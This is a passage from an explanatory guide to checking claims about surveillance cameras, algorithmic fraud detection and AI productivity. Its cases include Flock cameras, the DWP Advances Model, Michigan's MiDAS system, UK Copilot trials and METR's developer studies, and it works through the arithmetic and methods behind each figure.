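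The 11% also depends on how the analysis weights the agencies. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026), quoting West, reported that the result appears only when agencies that started with more thefts count for more. When agencies are weighted equally or by population, the number of thefts does not change significantly. For example, if thefts fall by 12% in a city that had 1,000 a year and don't change in ten towns that had 20 each, total thefts fall by 10%, but the average fall per agency is about 1%.

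Both weightings are valid. A national policymaker may care about the total, but a small town deciding whether to buy cameras should care more about what happened in places like it. Flock's summary does say that the effect was concentrated where theft was worst, which Flock takes as a sign that the cameras help most there. That may be true, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since agencies that buy cameras during a surge in thefts will tend to see thefts fall anyway. The pandemic and a social media craze for stealing Kia and Hyundai cars made thefts rise and fall at different times in different places, which makes regression to the mean harder to rule out.

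The ratio of vehicle thefts to other property crime is the more convincing result. It removes the influence of anything that affects all property crime in a city, such as a change in how the police record it, and the two groups of agencies had similar trends before the cameras arrived. It doesn't remove the influence of a campaign aimed only at car theft, or of the surge in Kia thefts. It could also understate the benefit, because plate readers may deter other crimes too, as Carr points out in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*.

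The cameras probably reduced car theft somewhat in the places that bought them, and 5% is a safer estimate than 11%. Flock's summary omits the 5.2% figure and the early fall in thefts, though it acknowledges that arrests had been rising beforehand. It also presents the study as identifying causal effects, while the paper's abstract says only that the cameras are "associated with" lower theft.

The rise in arrests gives a rough check on the census. Nationally, police cleared 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. A 15.9% increase would raise that to about 9.5%. If the cameras caused the whole increase, about 14% of the clearances at the higher rate would not have happened without them. That is an upper limit, and plate readers are especially suited to vehicle theft. Flock's 20% covers all crimes, so it would be a mistake to read it as the share of cases that only the cameras could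 solve.

### What Atlanta's clearance rates can test

In July 2026, Atlanta Community Press Collective compared the growth in the city's cameras with the share of crimes that its police cleared, using FBI data. The number of cameras connected to the police network rose from 3,300 in November 2021 to 28,626 in July 2026, but most clearance rates hardly changed.

| Crime | Cleared in 2021 | Cleared in 2025 | Lowest and highest, 2021–2025 |
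|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 53.4% | 48.0% | 48.0%–61.9% |
| Robbery | 25.5% | 25.4% | 25.4%–28.8% |
| Burglary | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.6%–12.3% |
| Vehicle theft | 9.9% | 10.2% | 3.9%–10.2% |
| Theft from vehicles | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.4%–2.8% |

These figures count against any claim that more cameras led to a large, lasting rise in the share of crimes solved, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. If the cameras raised Atlanta's arrests for vehicle theft by 16%, the clearance rate would rise by about 1.6 percentage points. The rate fell by six points between 2021 and 2024, when Kia thefts surged and police had far more cases to solve, and then recovered. Changes that large would hide a 1.6-point gain in one city's trend line. Clearance rates also can't show whether the cameras prevented thefts.

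Starting the comparison in 2021 is also a problem, because Flock is based in Atlanta and launched in 2017, so the city's detectives may already have been using plate readers. The 28,626 cameras are also mostly a different product. They run on Axon software and include private cameras whose owners let the police watch the video. The reporters could not test Flock's claim that clearance rates rise with each extra plate reader per officer, because neither the company nor the police has disclosed how many Flock cameras are in the area.

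Atlanta's police chief announced a homicide clearance rate of 77.55% for 2025, almost 30 percentage points higher than the rate in the FBI data, and the department did not respond when reporters asked about the difference. Until someone explains the difference, homicide clearances are a poor test of the cameras. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that one Atlanta detective had solved 35 homicides in 2025 using the company's technology. That could be true even if the clearance rate fell, as long as detectives would have solved most of those cases anyway.

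Flock Safety has used the same kind of trend in its own favour, analysing FBI data from January 2022 to December 2024 to argue that its cameras helped raise the clearance rate for violent crime in Oakland, California. Oakland's police started using the cameras in August 2024, so only the last five months of data could show any effect. If Oakland's rise is evidence for the cameras, then Atlanta's flat rates are evidence against them, and neither city's figures include a comparison.

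A fairer test would compare Atlanta with cities that had the same wave of Kia thefts but fewer plate readers. It would also follow each theft to its outcome, because the FBI data counts a clearance in the month it happens, which may be long after the crime. The FBI data would supply the other cities' crime figures, but Flock or the police would have to supply the number of plate readers in each city each year.

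## Checking claims of fraud caught and money saved

A fraud saving goes through several steps. A system flags a case, a member of staff reviews it and decides whether it is fraud, and the agency stops the payment or gets the money back. Only then does it have money it would otherwise have lost, and it still has to pay for the work. A published figure can come from any of these steps, so a checker needs to know which one. The last step can be written as a formula:

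> Net saving = money kept − money the agency would have kept anyway − cost of reviews − cost of the system − harm to people wrongly stopped

The second term, the counterfactual, is the fraud that other checks, tip-offs or ordinary debt collection would have dealt with anyway. Review costs include the time staff spend on honest cases. Harm is the hardest term to price because it includes things like rent arrears and days spent on an appeal, but leaving it out treats it as zero. An agency that can't price it can still publish how many people it wrongly stopped and for how long.

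### Universal Credit advances: £630 a rejection

Officials have published figures on several of these steps for the DWP's Advances Model, which scores new claimants' requests for an advance loan. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives the department's estimate that the model saved £4.4 million between 2022–23 and 2024–25. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that staff had rejected about 7,000 of the requests it flagged (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). The estimated saving is therefore about £630 per rejected request. The average advance in 2024–25 was about £570, so the department seems to have counted the full value of every rejected request as money saved.

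This estimate could be too high. An advance is a loan, so rejecting an honest applicant saves almost nothing. Rejected applicants can also apply again, and if a second request succeeds, the first rejection saved nothing. Other fraud checks might have caught some of the 7,000 anyway. But it could be too low if the model deterred fraudsters from applying, or if some of those it caught dropped a false claim for Universal Credit itself, which is worth far more than an advance.

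Schofield argued that better controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud than the model had directly. In 2020 auditors put advances fraud at £100–150 million over 18 months, or roughly £67–100 million a year. The department's estimate was £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25. Going by the midpoints, more than half of the fall since 2020 came before the model started work in May 2022. The midpoint has dropped by about £22 million since then, and the model's direct savings of about £1.5 million a year equal 7% of that drop. The ranges for 2021–22 and 2024–25 overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen at all between those years.

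The department has no figure for what the model cost, because it cannot separate that cost from its other spending on data analytics. It received £73 million for data and analytics over the same three years, so the model lost money if it used more than about 6% of that, without counting the cost of reviews. When Trendall asked in 2026 whether the returns had exceeded the spending, the department did not clarify.

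### Three times better than random

Caseworkers review the flagged requests alongside a random sample of low-scoring ones, without seeing the scores. DWP used these reviews in its July 2025 fairness assessment to calculate that the model was 2.9 times more effective than random selection. It divided the share of flagged requests that caseworkers confirmed as fraudulent by the share in a random sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". The sample can't have been half high-risk and half low-risk, because its fraud rate would then be at least half the rate among flagged requests, and the result couldn't be more than 2. The department probably took the same percentage of each group, in which case the sample would resemble all requests and 2.9 would be the model's lift.

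Verdicts can still be wrong when the score is hidden. The department treats a flagged request as correctly flagged if a caseworker refused payment, so an honest applicant who could not find the right documents may count as a fraud caught. Such mistakes inflate the savings but not necessarily the lift, because if caseworkers make them equally often among the random cases, the ratio moves towards 1.

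### Estimating how many flags were right

The lift alone doesn't show the model's precision. The department left the base rate and the number of flags out of the assessment, but outsiders can estimate both from its fairness tables.

Claimants aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44. A group's flag rate can't exceed 100%, so the model flagged at most 2.03% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 (100 ÷ 49.24). In the same tables, the rate for people aged 55 to 65 was 2.8 times that, or at most 5.7%, and every other group under 66 had a lower rate. People aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of requests, and the 35 to 44 group was the largest, so the model flagged less than 4% of all requests, whatever the exact mix of ages.

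The share of all fraud that the model catches equals the share of requests it flags multiplied by the lift. Here that is at most 4% × 2.9, or about 12%. The model therefore missed at least 88% of the fraud that caseworkers would have confirmed if they had reviewed every request.

The same limit gives a rough minimum for precision. If the model scored about as many requests as the 1.4 million advances the department paid in 2024–25, it flagged at most 56,000. With about 2,300 rejections a year, at least 4% of its flags were right. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* gives a figure of about one million people scored a year, which would raise the minimum to nearly 6%.

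The department estimated that fraud and error made up at most £60 million, or 7.5%, of the £0.8 billion it advanced, which gives a rough maximum of 2.9 times 7.5%, or about 22%. This figure is less reliable because it uses the value of requests instead of their number and leaves out fraud that the department stopped before payment.

| Share of flags that were right | Requests flagged a year | Approved after review | Cost per review that would cancel the saving |
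|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 56,000 | 54,000 | £26 |
| 10% | 23,000 | 21,000 | £63 |
| 22% | 10,600 | 8,300 | £137 |

Freedom-of-information rules value an hour of British officials' time at £25. At the low end of the range, the model's savings cover the cost of its reviews only if each takes about an hour or less, with nothing left to pay for the system. At the high end, each review could take more than five hours and the savings would still cover the cost. These are estimates, partly because the 2,300 is a three-year average, while the fairness tables cover only the last year.

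The department later sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) is dated 10 July and was published on 3 September. The first figures to look for in the assessment are the number of requests flagged, the fraud rate in the random sample and the annual cost, because each would replace an estimate made here.

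### Whom the model held up

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged each group and how often caseworkers then refused payment. Multiplying the two ratios shows how much fraud the model found per request.

| Group, and the group it is compared with | Flagged | Refused, if flagged | Fraud found per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, against 35–44 | 1.67 times as often | 1.21 times as often | 2.0 times as much |
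| Aged 45–54, against 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65, against 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |

The model was less accurate for older claimants. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers were 42% less likely to refuse the older group, so most of the extra reviews were of honest people.

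The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. The National Audit Office describes this group as over-referred, and the department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparity. But caseworkers refused flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals about equally often, as they would if the model were equally precise for both groups. The department also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a false request may look like an honest one from a foreign national. Even so, an honest non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely as an honest UK national to have to find extra evidence.

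IMA (2026), the body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, said the department had assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The disparity could still arise, because other details in a claim can be correlated with nationality. The department could not test for bias by race, sex or disability, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional questions.

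The median delay for requests that caseworkers approved was one day. Up to half of these applicants could have waited longer, and the figure leaves out honest applicants whom caseworkers refused. Even a day can matter to someone with no income until the first payment arrives.

### Changing what each overpayment is worth

The department's savings from all its work against fraud rose from £1.35 billion in 2023–24 to £2.0 billion in 2024–25, partly because it changed how it calculates them.

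The department adds the past overpayments it expects to recover to the future ones it thinks it has prevented. In 2023–24 it changed its assumptions about how much of each overpayment it would recover, how long the payments would have continued, and how many people close their claims because of an investigation. According to the National Audit Office, the department therefore valued overpayments detected from 2024–25 onwards more highly than those detected earlier.

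Suppose staff find that someone has received £100 a month too much for ten months. If the department expects to recover 60% of the £1,000 and assumes the error would have lasted another year, it counts a saving of £600 + £1,200, or £1,800. If it expects to recover 70% and assumes another 18 months, it counts £700 + £1,800, or £2,500, which is 39% more for the same error.

Something similar seems to have happened in Targeted Case Review, a programme in which agents check existing Universal Credit claims. Dividing its savings by the number of incorrect claims the agents found gives about £1,750 per claim in 2022–23, £1,840 in 2023–24 and £2,590 in 2024–25. The new assumptions probably explain some of the 41% jump in the last year. The rest could be due to agents finding larger errors, or to the department counting savings from earlier reviews in 2024–25. An outsider could isolate the effect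 of the new assumptions by asking for the 2024–25 total on the old ones.

The published cost of Targeted Case Review to the department was about £358 million over three years. The department estimated that it saved £581 million, or about £1.60 for every pound spent, for a net gain of £223 million.

In 2024–25, only 20% of the claims that agents reviewed were incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample that the department uses for its fraud statistics. On these figures, targeting did worse than random selection. The department replied that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. This is a fair objection, and the department's own equality analysis found that targeting uncovers more error, by around 12 percentage points. Publishing both rates with the same minimum error would show whether targeting does better than random selection.

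IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for review. The programme already selects claims with simple rules, so the AI's benefit is whatever it finds beyond what those rules find. Comparing it with random selection would credit it with gains that the department already had.

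### The US Treasury's $4 billion

In October 2024 the US Treasury, which makes most of the federal government's payments, announced that it had prevented and recovered more than $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in the fiscal year that had just ended. Nextgov/FCW's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* gives the breakdown:

| What the Treasury credited | Amount |
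|---|---|
| Identifying and prioritising high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion |
| Machine learning to catch cheque fraud | $1 billion |
| Risk-based screening | $500 million |
| More efficient payment scheduling | $180 million |

The Treasury explicitly credited machine learning with only about a quarter of the total. The other items may or may not involve AI. The total also mixes fraud with improper payments, which include the government's own mistakes.

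The Treasury classed the other three items, about $3.2 billion, as prevention, meaning the money never left its accounts and there is no repayment to trace. If an agency stops a payment in error and makes it a week later, nothing is saved, but the Treasury did not disclose whether it subtracts such cases. It declined to give more details because of "the nature of the schemes", although publishing a count of stopped payments that agencies later released would not reveal its detection methods.

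The $1 billion is easier to check in principle, because it is money recovered. Federal News Network's *Treasury giving agencies a fighting chance to prevent fraud* describes the method at an earlier stage, when the Treasury had run about 40 million cheques through the software. The software looks for anomalies, and the Treasury alerts the bank to suspicious cheques. Willkie's *US Treasury uses AI to recover more than $375 million* (2024), a law firm's summary, quotes the Treasury as saying the process speeds up recovery "from financial institutions". If a bank has already let a fraudster withdraw the money, recovery moves the loss from the taxpayer to the bank. Some of the money might also have come back without AI, but more slowly, and for that part the Treasury should count only the time saved as a benefit of the software.

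False alarms matter too. If the software wrongly flagged one honest cheque in a thousand, 40 million cheques would produce 40,000 false alarms. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Sterling Thomas (2025) warned Congress that when AI makes too many such errors, agencies spend more time finding its mistakes than it saves them. Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

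The Treasury compared the $4 billion with $652.7 million the year before. It confirmed that the earlier figure included $154.9 million prevented and $346.2 million recovered, which add up to only $501.1 million. The $346.2 million is also less than the $375 million that the Treasury had claimed for cheques alone in the same year in *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*. The Treasury most likely used different definitions.

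Even with consistent definitions, a sixfold rise would not show that detection had become six times better. The Treasury had found new users for its services, so it was probably screening more payments. Cheque fraud had also risen by 385% nationally since the pandemic, which left more to recover.

The next year's figure, for fiscal 2025, was higher still at $11.7 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Do Not Pay*, a page about its service for checking who is eligible for payments. But this total covers "potential" fraud and improper payments that the Treasury helped agencies prevent, detect and recover. Detecting a bad payment doesn't bring the money back, so this total is not comparable with the previous year's.

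Over the same year, federal agencies' estimates of improper payments rose by $24 billion to $186 billion, according to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026). This doesn't refute the Treasury's claim, because the estimates cover improper payments that agencies made, not those they stopped. But the savings have not yet visibly reduced the estimated total.

No published audit appears to have tested the $4 billion figure. Treasury Office of Inspector General (2025) examined whether the Treasury had complied with the law on reporting improper payments in fiscal 2024. *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), from the same office, examined the security and controls of the payment systems. The inspector general could test the cheque figure by drawing a random sample of the recoveries, matching each to a bank's repayment, and checking whether the Treasury would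 have reclaimed the money anyway.

### When most fraud findings were wrong

Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared benefit claims with employers' records and, when the two didn't match, sent the claimant a list of questions. People who did not answer in time could receive a fraud finding without any employee looking at the case. Many never saw the questions because the agency had sent them to online accounts they no longer used after their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

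The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Of the 40,195 that the computer made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but it was still very high, so an assurance that "a human always decides" is not evidence that the decisions are right.

Counting fraud findings would have made MiDAS look like a success, and the penalties brought in money. The state then had to refund people, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the false accusations. The settlement is a partial estimate of the harm in the net-saving formula, but it does not cover everything people lost, and some had gone bankrupt by then.

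In June 2026 Britain's National Audit Office found that the tax department had made errors in a crackdown on Child Benefit fraud, partly because of staffing problems, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026). The auditors still thought the department had been right to look for innovative solutions.

A low number of appeals would not have revealed the problem in Michigan, since people can't appeal a finding they don't know about. A checker should ask how many of the accused replied, and what share of the findings against those people the agency overturned. If many people never replied, the checker needs to re-examine a random sample of the findings.

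## Checking claims of time saved and higher productivity

A saved hour usually isn't recorded anywhere, unlike a prevented overpayment, which should appear in somebody's accounts. Organisations therefore have to estimate the time that AI saves, and the result depends heavily on whether they ask workers how much time a tool saves them, time people doing the same task with and without it, or count how much work people finish over several months.

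### Why the three methods disagree

Asking workers how much time they save is inexpensive and can cover every kind of task. But workers have to guess how long a job would have taken without the tool, and they may forget the time they spent rewording requests and correcting mistakes. Their answers also leave out any extra work for the colleagues who check the results.

Researchers can time people at work instead of relying on their guesses about time saved. In an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a small web server, and those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished in 55.8% less time than those without it. A review, *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), reports that the largest gains have come from controlled experiments like this one. Experimenters tend to pick short, self-contained tasks, which suit AI, while most jobs include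 a lot of other work. If AI halves the time for a task that fills a fifth of the week, it frees a tenth of the week.

Others can misstate even a careful measurement when they cite it. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes the 55.8% reduction in task time as an increase in productivity. But someone who needs 55.8% less time for each task can complete about 126% more tasks in an hour. A checker should find out whether a percentage describes time or output.

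Studies of output over months usually find smaller gains. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), AI made customer-support staff 14–15% more productive on average, and novices 34%. The same paper cites three field experiments in which 4,867 programmers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant.

Counting output can mislead too, because it may miss extra work and problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, describes data logged automatically from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual programmers were still producing more in May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per programmer and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Growth rates alone don't show whether the teams gained or lost. For example, if reviewing goes from two hours a week to four, it uses up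 a saving of two hours, however much output rises.

### The UK government's 26 minutes a day

From the end of September to December 2024, 20,000 British civil servants in 12 organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 days a year.

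Nobody timed the users in the Copilot trial. Near the end, a survey asked them to choose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. Counting the top range as 60 minutes may have made the average slightly too low, but the mix of respondents probably made it too high. Just over a third of licence holders (7,115) answered, and only 2% of respondents had never used the tool, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. Most users also wanted to keep Copilot, which gave them a reason to rate it generously.

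The Government Digital Service made clear that the savings were self-reported, but others repeated the figure as fact. *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) said that civil servants "saved 26 minutes per day". Microsoft described the result as less time on administration and "more time delivering what matters", although the trial could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

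The Department for Business and Trade was one of the 12 organisations, and it ran its own, more detailed study of its 1,000 licences. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) differs from the larger study in several ways:

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000, across 12 organisations | 1,000, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random |
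| Main evidence | One survey near the end | A diary of every Copilot task for a week |
| Responses | 7,115 | 300 |
| Deducts unused outputs and extra tasks | No | Yes |
| Observes people working | No | 11 sessions |
| Result | 26 minutes saved a day | Savings on most kinds of task, but no robust evidence of higher productivity |

In the diaries, staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. Suppose someone spends half an hour with Copilot on a summary that would have taken two hours by hand. The unadjusted saving is an hour and a half. But the department counted a loss of half an hour if the person threw the summary away or would never have written one without Copilot. After these adjustments, the average saving on brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5 hours, and image generation went from saving 1.5 hours to losing 0.5 hours.

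Multiplying each average by the number of tasks in the diaries gives an average saving of about 55 minutes per working day for the 300 respondents before the adjustments, and about 24 after them. The adjustments may be too harsh, since they count every extra task as worthless. But if the licence holders who did not return a diary saved nothing, the average across all 1,000 was only about 7 minutes. The 24 minutes is close to the government-wide 26, but the similarity is only weak support because the larger survey made no such deductions. The department also warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments.

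Microsoft's usage data allow a check that doesn't rely on memory. The department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, they would have needed to save an average of about 23 minutes per action. That is possible for summarising a long meeting but unlikely for an email, for which the diaries recorded a saving of about 12 minutes. Staff at the other organisations may have used Copilot more, and their usage data would show whether they did.

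The department also watched a few people work. On each task, three people used Copilot and two or three did not, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Quality with Copilot (out of 5) | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 3 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.7 | 3.5 |
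| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1 | 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

People with Copilot made the slides much faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while people without it scored 5, so time alone is a poor measure. The Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which staff reported saving time on data analysis. The department concluded that bias had little effect because the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, but the groups were too small to support that conclusion or its opposite.

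The evaluation doesn't show that Copilot failed to raise productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed the pilot's participants getting more done, but the department interviewed only six such colleagues. It also collected little data on productivity because that was not a key aim of the evaluation.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences, adjusted for differences between the groups such as job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The answers were still self-reported, and the department had no data from before the trial. It had given licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have differed from other staff in ways the survey missed. The evaluation also estimated savings of 26 minutes for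 searching for information and 25 minutes for email. Since both exceed 19, the headline figure is probably an average across eight kinds of task, not a total for the day. If so, it can't be compared directly with the government-wide figure of 26 minutes.

### Turning 8,700 hours into a saving

If all 20,000 people in the trial saved 26 minutes a day, they would save about 8,700 hours between them. Dividing by a working day of 7.4 hours gives about 1,170 full-time posts. At the official rate of £25 an hour, they would be worth about £217,000 a day. Before the government could count any of this as a saving, several things would have to be true:

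- The people who did not answer the survey saved as much as those who did. If they saved nothing, the total falls to about 3,100 hours, or 420 posts.
- Users' guesses were right on average, and included the time they spent writing requests and checking the answers.
- They needed the work that Copilot helped with. A faster summary that nobody reads saves nothing.
- Copilot did not make more work for others, such as colleagues who had to read longer documents or correct mistakes.
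- People put the time to good use. Some interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade spent it on higher-value work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk.
- Managers could combine the minutes. It takes about 17 people saving 26 minutes each to free one full day's work, and the other 16 must be able to take over the seventeenth person's job.
- The value exceeded the cost of licences, training and support.

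A department can benefit without cutting posts, for example by answering letters sooner or reducing overtime, but it should be able to show that waiting times or overtime fell. Better work and less tired staff are also benefits, though they don't reduce a budget.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the clearest test of workers' estimates. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one.

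Becker and colleagues found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. One possible reason is that typing less feels like progress, even when writing requests, waiting and checking the code fill the time.

The trial covered tools from February to June 2025, and the uncertainty range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The trial is therefore not good evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, and AI coding tools have improved greatly since. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool is speeding them up.

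METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The first trial had found that AI slowed programmers down, but in February METR (2026) estimated that ten programmers from that trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed some of the work that AI speeds up most. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours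 hard to record.

METR released its data, so an outsider could reanalyse it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI made work 6% faster overall, and 12% faster on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference isn't due to chance, workers may be better at judging which tasks AI helps with than how much time it saves.

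### Faster work and more valuable work

Newer models have made it much less likely that AI slows people down, but large estimates of its benefits still need checking. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

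Both answers could be right. A researcher might build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but the chart may matter little to the project, and without AI the researcher would not have made it. Counting the nine hours as saved would be a mistake, much as it was with the civil servants' extra summaries. Similarly, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that merging eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research.

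The survey's results are also open to doubt. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR examined seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

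### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The British departments published their methods, but a private firm usually doesn't have to, and it is outside freedom-of-information law. In Australia, a trade union found another way to challenge a company's claim.

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, began using an AI voice bot to answer customer calls. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reported that the bot identified what a caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist if necessary. The next month the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reported that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

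Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts about whether 2,000 fewer calls a week could justify cutting 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 full-time staff work 1,710 hours, so the calls would have had to average about 51 minutes to fill that time. The bot dealt with tasks such as checking customers' identities and balances. If those took six minutes each, 2,000 calls would fill about five jobs. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or had other reasons for the cuts. The staff time saved would be smaller if the 2,000 included calls that the bot answered and then passed to a person.

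Staff had better evidence. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reported that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. Commonwealth Bank refused to disclose its call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August 2025 the bank reversed the decision after a three-week review, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. A bank spokesperson told Information Age, a magazine for Australian technology professionals, that the bank had not considered all the relevant business factors and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". The bank apologised and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

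The bank withdrew its claim that it no longer needed the jobs, but its statement did not explain the figure of 2,000 calls. The bot could have handled that many while total calls rose for other reasons, in which case the bank would have needed even more staff without it. The bank's mistake would then have been to assume that staff had less work because the bot had taken some over. Call volumes, overtime and waiting times for the year before and the year after the launch would have shown whether this happened.

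### What outsiders can get from a private firm

Employees can describe what a company leaves out of its announcements, such as growing queues, unfilled vacancies and work that has moved to another team. They have an interest in keeping their jobs, so a checker should ask for rosters or overtime notices that support their account. A tribunal can press an employer to explain itself, but the Commonwealth Bank dispute shows that an employer may concede before the evidence becomes public.

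Legislators can question companies too. The House of Representatives Standing Committee on Economics questions Australia's four largest banks at yearly public hearings, and the banks' job cuts were expected to dominate the November 2026 hearings. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) cites a union estimate that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs had disappeared in two years, many of them because banks had moved the work abroad or used AI to do it. The committee could ask each bank how many jobs it cut for each reason, since moving a job abroad is not a productivity gain from AI.

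Company accounts give totals for staff, costs and profit, and securities regulators can act against firms that mislead investors about AI. But the totals rarely show what caused a change. ANZ, another of the four banks, reported that 3,500 employees had left in the year to September 2026 and that profit had risen by 23%. Neither figure shows how much AI contributed, and interest rates, offshoring or unusual costs in the previous year could all affect profit. Accounts are more useful for testing whether a claim is plausible. If a company with 10,000 office staff says that AI saves each of them 26 minutes a day, the saving equals about 590 posts. Over a few years, either its staff costs should grow more slowly than its business or it should be able to name the extra work those staff did.

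Surveys can cover many firms at once, but official business surveys often measure the use of AI rather than its benefits. Surveys that ask executives whether AI has raised profits again rely on self-reports, from people who may have approved the spending. Counting the firms that report "any effect" also gives tiny and large gains equal weight.

Recent evidence from workers suggests that much AI use has yet to pay off. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a November study of technical staff, asked what kind of value the past week's tasks with AI coding agents had created. Of those who answered, 59% named experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value, though some of that learning may pay off later. The survey's question about hours saved also left out the time people spent on their colleagues' AI-generated material. An executive who reports higher profit should be able to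 name the cost that fell or the sales that rose, and a checker can look for either in the accounts.

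## When AI developers report on their own models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also publish claims about their models' benefits, and they usually hold even more of the evidence than a bank or a police force does. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic builds the model, runs it, stores the conversations and chooses which results to release. Sometimes it also uses the model to measure the benefits.

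| Claim | What only the developer holds | What an outsider can test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Users save time | Real conversations and their timing | Timed trials with recruited users |
| Fewer harmful or false answers | Real conversations, and older versions of the model | The current model's answers to the tester's own questions |
| Faster research inside the company | Scores of unreleased models, training records, staff | Scores of released models |
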